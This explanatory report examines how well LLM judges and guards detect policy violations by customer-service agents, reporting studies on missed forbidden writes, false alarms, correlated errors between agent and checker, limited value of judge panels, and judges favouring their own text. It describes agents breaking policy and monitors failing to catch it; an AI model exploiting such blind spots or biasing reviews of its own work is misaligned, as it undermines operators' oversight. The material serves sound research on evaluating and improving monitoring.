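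But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and the study can't show how often this happened because it had no group that saw deliberately wrong verdicts. Agreement between the annotators hardly changed. They disagreed on 22 runs before seeing the verdict and 18 afterwards, yet their kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa fell because it corrects for chance agreement, which rose as the annotators labelled more runs as failures.

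Deference would be a particular problem in the cascade, where 490 of the 530 cases are false alarms. If reviewers confirmed all 40 real violations and accepted 5% of the false alarms, about 25 of their 65 confirmed violations would be wrong.

It makes sense for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the checker's, then read its reasons and revise if necessary. The operator should keep both the original and revised verdicts. The revised verdict is probably better for deciding the case, since the checker may have detected something the reviewer missed, but the original is better for measuring the checker because the checker didn't influence it. The audit plan in *HAS-Bench* goes further by having two people label each case independently and a third settle disagreements. This would at least double the reviewers' work, which would be expensive for all 530 cases, but an operator could do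 it for a sample. The sample should include some of the 9,350 outputs that the judge passed, since otherwise reviewers would never see any of the 40 violations among them.

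## How accurately language models judge compliance

The LLM judge in the invented cascade caught half of the violations that reached it and wrongly flagged 5% of compliant runs. Real judges vary widely. In a test, some passed almost every violation, while others flagged most of the compliant cases. In one study, adding the policy to a judge's prompt replaced its false passes with false alarms.

### Consistent verdicts, mostly passes

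Im's main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. It read the customer's reason for getting in touch, the messages and the tool calls, but not the policy or the reference answer. It judged each of the 2,160 runs twice, and a run failed only if both verdicts were failures. The two verdicts matched on 98.2% of runs, but the judge failed only about 4% of runs, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with so few failures would match about 90% of the time.

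The benchmark marked 1,007 of the runs as failures, and the judge passed 929 of these (92%). The judge failed only 17 runs that the benchmark passed. The overall agreement rate was 56.2%, and the 929 runs account for almost all of the disagreement.

A run can fail the benchmark without breaking the policy, so Im compared the evaluators with the labels that Im and a colleague had given 120 runs, weighted to represent all 2,160. Their labels covered two questions besides policy compliance:

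| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the customer's request correctly? | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Did the agent comply with the policy? | 65.0%, then 74.2% | 0.32, then 0.31 |
| Did the agent make a write when one was needed, and only then? | 75.0% | 0.48 |

Between the two rounds of reviewing policy compliance, the reviewers agreed to judge the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would pass. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

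In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a write that the policy did not allow. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the whole policy in its prompt. Each tool result in the transcripts had been cut to 600 characters, so the judge might have missed relevant facts. When given the full text, it passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

The boundary evaluator caught all 11, using information the judges did not have about whether each task calls for a write. It could hardly have missed any, because a run counted as one of the 11 only if the agent made a write when none was due and the reviewers considered that decision wrong. The larger set of 53 runs in which the reviewers found any fault with the decision to write is a fairer test. The evaluator caught 24 of these. Most of the others were writes with the wrong content or timing, which it cannot check.

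### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Im repeated the test on the 120 labelled runs with two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the 2026 reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges in this table saw full transcripts. The last row shows the results of a rule that calls every run compliant.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong write decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement with reviewers on policy |
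|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 46.0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 24 | 2 | 59.5% |
| Benchmark scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 65.3% |
| Always "compliant" | 11 | 0 | 0 | 68.8% |

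The policy made little difference to the two older models. When given the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also gave failing verdicts to 40 of the 55 runs that the reviewers considered correct in every respect. If an airline had people review every run that Sol failed, they would read most of the compliant runs.

Some of the 40 may reflect a different standard rather than a misreading. The reviewers judged compliance by the final state, but a judge given the whole policy may also fail an agent for skipping a procedure. This seems unlikely to explain most of the 40, since near-misses, for example, occurred in fewer than one in ten of the airline runs that Rabinovich and colleagues examined. The sample is also small, so even a judge that catches 11 of 11 violations could have a true recall of about 76%.

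On the policy question, no evaluator matched the reviewers more often than a rule that always answers "compliant", but plain agreement favours that rule when most runs are compliant. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be calculated from Im's published rates. It is close to 0 for GPT-4.1 mini, about 0.15 for Sol with or without the policy, and about 0.3 for benchmark scoring. Sol's verdicts therefore carry some information about compliance, even though they match the reviewers less often than the "always compliant" rule does. The boundary evaluator's kappa is also about 0, so its success with forbidden writes did not extend to compliance in general.

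All three judge models came from one company and used the same basic prompt, so other models or prompt wordings might give different results. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, which makes it hard to say how good a judge could be on this question.

### A narrower question that people find easy

Mishra and colleagues gave their judge one policy at a time, with the relevant part of the conversation and the tool evidence. The judge had to answer "violation" or "no violation" and give a one-sentence reason. It checked four of the 20 policies in their booking service. These four required the agent to mention premium options when available, suggest a return flight where one was plausible, get confirmation before changing data, and keep internal pricing codes private.

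Two of the researchers independently labelled 208 of these questions, taken from 85 conversations. They disagreed on one, giving a kappa of 0.985. On the other 207, the judge agreed with them on only 39.6%, with a kappa of 0.08.

| | Researchers: violation | Researchers: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 38 | 121 |
| Judge passes | 4 | 44 |

The judge's recall was 90%, but its specificity was only 27%. A rule that never flagged anything would have matched the researchers' judgments on 80% of the questions.

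The judge's flags were most reliable for unmentioned premium options, where 65% were right. That share fell to 18% for revealing pricing codes, 12% for suggesting a return flight and zero for missing confirmations. The booking agent rarely changed any data. In one set of 50 test conversations, it held six itineraries, made three bookings and cancelled nothing, so there was almost nothing to confirm. A program could have first checked whether the agent had changed any data, and asked the judge about confirmation only if it had.

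As in Im's study, the judge's consistency was a poor guide to its accuracy. In an earlier check, it had given the same label more than 90% of the time when asked again. The conversations may have been unusually misleading for this judge, because Mishra and colleagues trained their simulated customers partly on its verdicts.

### Why reviewers agreed in one study and not the other

Im's reviewers had to apply a whole policy to a whole conversation, while Mishra and colleagues answered one question about one policy. Small disagreements add up over a long policy. Suppose 15 clauses are relevant to a run, two reviewers agree on each clause 98% of the time, and each reviewer fails the run if they find a single violation. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every clause in only about 74% (0.98¹⁵) of the runs that look compliant. This happens to be close to the agreement in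 Im's second round.

Reviewers can also overlook things in a long record. In *Catching One in Five*, two reviewers read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent and looked for defects of any kind. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed.

The choice of reviewers and cases probably mattered too. The two labellers in Mishra and colleagues' study were co-authors and presumably shared an understanding of its policies, whereas Im's colleague had no part in designing that study. Im also favoured disputed runs, so the effects of reviewer and case selection can't be separated.

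It would be sensible for an operator to have people label each clause separately, because the operator can then trace a disagreement to a particular rule. But a question can be hard for a language model even when people largely agree on the answer, as the 39.6% figure shows.

### One turn against a whole conversation

Language models also do worse when they have to get a whole conversation right. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COMPLIBENCH* on 318 simulated conversations with contact-centre agents for airlines, healthcare and insurance. They used language models to expand real companies' guidelines into a larger collection. To create violations, they replaced some rules in the agent's instructions with incompatible ones. For example, an agent might keep talking to a customer whom the original rule required it to transfer to a person. Because they knew which rule the agent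 was following at each turn, they could label the violations automatically.

The judge received the original guidelines and had to identify which rule applied to each agent turn and whether the agent broke it. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The ranges below cover the three industries. A compliant turn counted as correct only if the judge named the right rule and found no violation, but on a violating turn the judge only had to flag a violation. A conversation counted as correct only if the judge got every rule and every verdict right.

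| Judge | Violating turns flagged | Compliant turns correct | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

Gemini 3 Pro judged every turn correctly in about half of the conversations, although its scores on individual turns look good. Its mistakes seem to cluster in the same conversations. If they had been independent, about 30% of healthcare conversations would have had no mistakes, given its scores there, but 57% had none.

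The whole-conversation score is stricter than most operators would need, because it counts naming the wrong rule as a mistake even if the verdict is right. Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes on compliant turns and found that 57% came from choosing the wrong rule or step. In one case, the agent politely ended a call after arranging a transfer. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but named the transfer rule instead of the one for closing a call.

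Choosing the wrong rule accounted for a larger share of the mistakes on violating turns, at 70%. In these cases, the agent's behaviour resembled a legitimate step from elsewhere in the procedure, so GPT-5 matched it to that step and passed it. GPT-5 also accepted actions that were only similar to the required ones. On compliant turns, it sometimes invented requirements, such as exact wording.

These detection rates probably understate how well the judges would do on ordinary violations. Yang and colleagues kept a replacement rule only if one model confirmed that it changed the agent's behaviour and another model, judging against the original rule, missed the violation. This makes the test demanding but excludes violations that judges find easy.

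### Judges trained for the task

The trained judge in the table is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,400 airline examples with reasoning written by GPT-5. Training roughly tripled the share of violations it flagged. On whole conversations, it then outperformed GPT-5 in all three industries, but it outperformed Gemini 3 Pro only in airlines, the industry it was trained on. The healthcare and insurance results show that some of the skill transferred, but the same automated method produced the violations for training and testing, and agents' natural mistakes may look different.

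In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that judges proposed tool calls one at a time, before they run. Its input is the customer's request, the call, the policy and the relevant data. The policies set restrictions such as spending limits or access only to a user's own records. Every violation involved a tool the agent was allowed to use, so the guard had to check how the agent was using it.

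To collect test cases, the researchers had one language model write requests meant to lead to compliant or forbidden calls. An agent that had not seen the policy then proposed calls, and a simulated environment ran them. A program and a language model labelled the calls, and people reviewed the labels. In a later blind review of 100 cases, 98% of the verdicts matched the labels. This is another narrow question on which people agree, although the researchers had already removed cases that failed review or that the program could not decide.

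Half of the test cases were violations. The "familiar" environments below were new to the guard but belonged to groups used in training, while the "unfamiliar" ones came from other groups.

| Guard | Violations let through: familiar | Violations let through: unfamiliar | Compliant cases blocked: familiar | Compliant cases blocked: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 19.1% |
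| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

Even GPT-6-luna, a much newer model than most of the judges in the other studies, missed some violations and wrongly blocked some cases on questions that concerned only one tool call. The trained guard missed the fewest violations. In familiar environments, it missed fewer than Haiku but wrongly blocked more cases by the same amount. In unfamiliar environments, it made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Haiku.

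Training seems to have changed how the guard responded to violations more than its ability to detect them. The guard could answer "pass", "monitor", "verify", "modify" or "block", and only "block" stopped a call. In the familiar environments, it answered "verify" or something stronger for 96.7% of violating calls before training and 96.8% afterwards. The main change was that it blocked many of the calls for which it had previously answered "verify". Measuring only blocked calls would have underestimated how many violations the guard detected before training.

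The trained guard did much worse on recordings of several agents working together. It let a violation through in 18.75% of the violating recordings and wrongly blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant ones. At about 15 calls per recording, a false-alarm rate of only 7% per call would produce a false alarm in two thirds of compliant recordings, if the guard's mistakes were independent. The estimate is rough because there were only 18 compliant recordings, and Shang and colleagues used the test data while adapting the guard to this format. An operator should ask whether a published false-alarm rate applies to a single call or to a whole run.

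### What the judge noticed and what the system recorded

A judge can notice a violation without its verdict having any effect. *Catching One in Five* examined a live agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using a test program to write the customers' messages. After each conversation, a judge gave separate pass or fail verdicts on brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent. It could also use a free-text note to describe a suspected bug. A separate gate decided whether the conversation as a whole passed.

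In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the system caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. These low rates, including the "one in five" in the title, measure the performance of the whole system, not the judge's ability to detect problems.

The judge, however, noted a suspected bug in 125 of the latest 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had no category for either, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. For example, a customer said they had just realised they were allergic to dairy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should have checked the cart for dairy, but the judge recorded the case as a matter of tone.

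A better category would not have changed the outcome, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. None of the 125 notes led to a failure.

The researchers conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the form and the gate discarded its notes. The second claim follows from how the software works, but the first is less certain because nobody checked whether each note was right. The two people who reviewed 80 conversations found a defect in only 16 between them, or 20%, while the judge reported one in 57% of the 220. The samples may not be comparable, but the difference suggests that many notes were false alarms. Connecting the notes to the gate without checking them could have stopped many good orders.

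### What removing the reference costs

Comparing benchmark scoring with a judge's scoring changes both the evaluator and the information it has. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the reference by showing the same judges the same tool calls with and without a correct list of calls. The study concerns the correctness of tool calls rather than their compliance with a policy, but it shows what a judge loses without a reference answer.

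Five models produced tool calls for 3,808 simulated business tasks. Six judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the choice of tools, their parameters, their order and whether they covered the request. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers compared these with a program's scores, which used the reference in both conditions:

match = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

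The following match rates are averages of the published results over all models and judges. A harder version of a task had the same correct calls but a vaguer request.

| Version of the task | Judge has the reference | Judge has no reference |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Hard | 80.9% | 78.6% |

Removing the reference lowered the match rate by about two percentage points on the hard versions and did not change it on the others. The largest drop on the hard versions was for the weakest model's calls, from 76.2% to 70.6%.

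The published match rates don't show how many bad calls each judge caught, so they don't establish that judges barely need references. A judge that gives everything full marks gets a match rate equal to the program's score, which makes it appear as accurate as the model it is judging. The prompt without a reference told judges to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues told judges to start from half marks instead, the match rate on hard tasks rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models, but by no more than one point for the other three. The original prompt had therefore led judges to miss some of the mistakes in poor work.

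Judges also agreed with one another more often without the reference, on 92.6% of scores instead of 79.1%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the prompt pushing the judges towards the same answer, not to real consensus. An operator who treats agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy could therefore be misled.

A reference did not help every judge. On average, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's match rate by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. The researchers found that these judges marked down workable sequences of calls for differing from the reference. They then gave two judges the reference for an unrelated task. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored almost the same as with no reference, which suggests that it ignored the irrelevant reference. On medium and hard tasks, Gemini scored exactly the same as with the correct reference, and well below its score with none. Having a reference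 seems to have affected Gemini's score more than what the reference contained.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) also used judges without reference answers. Their judges evaluated tool calls by models that take spoken requests, and different commercial judges ranked those models in broadly the same order. Open Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the commercial judges more than 80% of the time, so they could be an option for companies that cannot send customer data to an outside provider.

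Stable rankings help in choosing between agents, but they don't show that individual verdicts are right. If every judge missed half of each agent's violations, the ranking could still be correct. The rankings were stable across judges, which doesn't show that they would stay the same without the reference.

### What makes judges lenient or over-strict

Experiments that changed only one part of the prompt provide the best evidence. Telling judges to start from full marks made them lenient towards poor tool calls. Adding the policy hardly affected GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini but made GPT-5.6 Sol over-strict, and adding a reference had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models may make more use of a long document, including to find reasons to fail a run, but two models from different tests are not enough to establish this.

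The effects of other conditions are harder to separate because the studies used different models and tasks. Judges were often lenient when they gave one verdict on a long conversation that ended well, or when a violation resembled a legitimate step from another part of the procedure. They were often over-strict about omissions, because a judge can claim at almost any turn that the agent should have suggested a return flight or asked for confirmation, whereas a violation such as a forbidden cancellation requires a particular event. Combining many verdicts makes the over-strictness worse if a single flag fails the whole run.

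Making a judge stricter often means it misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. A better-structured question can reduce both errors. When Shang and colleagues asked their untrained guard a single direct question in familiar environments, it let through 24.5% of violations and blocked 10.7% of compliant cases. A prompt that broke the decision into parts reduced these rates to 16.1% and 7.7%, and both rates also fell in unfamiliar environments.

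## Why a second model can repeat the first model's mistakes

An LLM judge that misses some violations can still be useful if it catches mistakes the agent failed to notice. The case for adding a second model assumes that checking a run is easier than carrying it out, that the checker's errors are independent of the agent's, and that the checker's verdict reflects whether the run followed the policy. The judges in the previous section cast doubt on the last assumption, since some gave nearly the same verdict every time and were still often wrong. The first two assumptions can fail even if a judge does well in a test, because most tests measure the judge alone, not with the agent it will check.

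### Whether checking is easier than doing

An agent that handles a cancellation has to hold a conversation, choose tools and decide when to act. Its checker reads the finished trace and only has to compare one tool call with a few conditions, which the operator can ask about one at a time. Some mistakes are also much easier to recognise than to avoid, such as when one agent overlooked a cheaper car in its search results.

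This advantage shrinks when checking means answering the agent's question again. If a customer wants to cancel because a grandparent is ill, the checker, like the agent, has to decide whether the insurance covers that reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake, and rejects the right answer to any question it got wrong. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. A judge that reads the agent's reasons might do better, since it could recognise a good argument that it would not have thought of.

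Judges also make mistakes on conditions that are easy to check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether texts met criteria that a program can decide exactly, such as "no commas", and the models were right 81% to 91% of the time. A layered check gives such conditions to programs first, so the judge gets the remaining questions, which may be about as hard for it as they were for the agent.

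### When two checkers miss the same violation

Two checkers' errors are independent if one checker is no more or less likely to miss a violation when the other has missed it. Error correlation (ρ) measures how far the errors are from being independent.

Let E₁ be 1 if the first checker misses a violation and 0 if it catches it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Suppose each checker misses a share p of violations. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the share that both miss minus p², and each has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

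ρ = (share both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives:

share both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each checker misses 20% of violations, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16ρ.

| Error correlation | Violations both miss | Chance that the second misses a violation the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The same arithmetic applies when the agent takes the place of the first checker. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 20% of ineligible cancellation requests, and the checker wrongly approves 20% of ineligible requests in a general test. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the checker will pass 60% of the forbidden cancellations the agent makes, three times the rate in the test. An operator should therefore measure a checker's recall on the agent's violations where possible.

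Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose half of all violations are so obvious that neither model misses any, and each model misses 40% of the rest, independently of the other. Each model then misses 20% of all violations, and both miss 8%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, entirely because some violations are harder to detect than others. Replacing the second model would not remove this correlation unless the new model found different violations hard.

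### How similar models' errors are

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a public HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

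Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on their errors by 6.6 percentage points on the HuggingFace questions and 2.2 points on HELM. Having the same base architecture, which was known only for the HuggingFace models, raised it by 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, and on the HuggingFace questions the difference was about 5 points. This could be because strong models mostly fail on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee a different model either. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the companies had no publicly stated connection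 between the models.

The 60% figure can't replace ρ in the formula because it isn't an error correlation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only the second. For a yes-or-no verdict on compliance, that measure would always be 100%, because two checkers that are both wrong about a run must have given the same verdict.

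Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured ρ itself by having 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. They use the formula for checkers with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The average correlation between the models' answers was 0.25, after adjusting for their tendency to say yes. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent.

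They also tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between paired models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the reason was that some cross-family pairs included less accurate models.

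Under this formula, making checkers more accurate can reduce shared misses more than making their errors less correlated. For two checkers that each miss 20% of violations, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each checker's miss rate to 15% lowers that share to 6.8%. Choosing a checker from another vendor therefore makes little sense if it is noticeably less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge fixed claims, so the correlation between an agent and its checker could be higher than 0.25.

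An operator also can't assume that a correlation between two models on one task will hold on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. In a study of LLM judges described below, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. The first study correlated the size of each model's deviations and the second correlated whether each verdict was wrong, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to discourage choosing a pair by reputation.

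### What a panel of judges adds

If two judges share many errors, an operator might add more. Suppose k judges have errors with the same variance v, and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is:

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n independent judges, it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

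n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges can never raise it above that limit.

| Error correlation | Effective votes from 3 judges | From 9 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine model judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to deciding whether a customer's words meet a condition in a policy. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. By the formula, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes.

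A panel of nine judges was right by majority vote on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

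Some of these items were ambiguous, which could explain part of the correlation, but the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.93, partly because there were fewer judges and partly because the best ones tended to fail on the same items.

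A panel still has some value. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random, and an operator needs labelled cases to identify the best one. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of models and prompts. It estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. Correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

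The effective number of votes can also overstate how much extra models help on the hardest cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46 on one set of 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of those questions, far more than a standard statistical model based on that average predicted. This was still true with only one model per provider. An average over pairs can hide a small group of cases that every model gets wrong, and in a compliance check these might all involve the same clause.

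### Programs written from the same specification

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before LLM judges existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and a vote among the programs is supposed to mask any one program's faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs for a simulated anti-missile system and barred them from discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

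Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. Shared faults affected programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases because of rounding.

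Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had used and corrected. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that the method never works. Some of the method's supporters disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

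In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several vendors, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

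Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. It removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that a majority shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

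Having two models write the cancellation check from the same policy carries a similar risk. The two-language translation method described earlier reduces that risk only modestly.

### Preference for a model's own text

A judge may also favour its own text. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers for their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating preference from quality.

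*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favored their own answers, by between 0.32 places (the smaller Qwen model) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers best on average, and it placed them only 0.97 places higher than those judges did.

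Hiding the names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of 200 questions. Removing the list of scoring criteria made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that judges respond to familiar style or reasoning. But doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings show that judges ranked their own answers differently than other judges did, but not which judge was right.

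Compliance checkers usually give a pass or fail verdict on one run instead of ranking several. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference with such verdicts than when a judge compares two outputs. For each judge, they calculated the ratio of how often it wrongly passed its own failures to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On simple writing instructions, the ratio was between about 1 and 1.5, and for most judges it was not clearly above 1. When judges predicted whether code would pass particular tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although four of the 12 judges showed no clear preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this task, at 97%, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a strong bias towards the judge's own work.

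This ratio may not measure a preference for the text. If GPT-5 wrote faulty code because it misunderstood the problem, it might misunderstand it again when judging the code. Pombal and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing outputs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio remained above 7 wherever there were enough cases to calculate it. But a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5 would produce the same pattern.

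*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that self-preference depends on labels. Judges scored selections made by models, so writing style could not influence the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. This fits with Ansari and colleagues' results if style causes the bias in blind tests of written answers. An operator should therefore avoid telling a checker that it is reviewing its own work, but should not expect this to remove the bias when the trace contains the agent's writing.

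Text written by the agent can also sway a judge from any vendor, if only because judges tend to rate longer answers more highly.

### Four causes and what removes them

When the checker passes a violation, the agent and checker may appear to have made the same mistake for the same reason. There are at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies. In the airline's case:

- **Shared training.** Both models assume that a customer with Gold membership can cancel for free, because many airlines allow this, although the policy says that membership makes no difference.
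- **Preference for its own text.** The checker is the same model as the agent and finds the agent's explanation for the cancellation convincing.
- **An ambiguous clause.** Both models think that the customer only has to ask within 24 hours, whereas the airline meant that the cancellation must go through by then.
- **Missing evidence.** Neither model can see that the ticket is under a payment dispute.

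The table gives the likely effect of four common remedies. A fresh context means the checker starts a new conversation and doesn't see the agent's private reasoning or any statement about who wrote the trace.

| Cause | Different vendor | Fresh context | Narrower question | Program check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Helps somewhat | No effect | May help if it quotes the clause | Removes it if the code is right |
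| Preference for its own text | Removes most of it | Removes the effect of labels | Little effect | Removes it |
| Ambiguous clause | May expose it through disagreement | No effect | Helps only if it settles the meaning | Applies one reading to every run |
| Missing evidence | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps only if it can query the data |

Using a verifier from a different vendor than the agent's helps most against self-preference, which is one reason to be wary of using the same vendor for both. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured the two answers from their own model family, on average, about as much as they favoured their own answer, although one of those two answers was the judge's own. A different vendor helps less with mistakes that come from shared training, because models' errors are correlated across vendors too.

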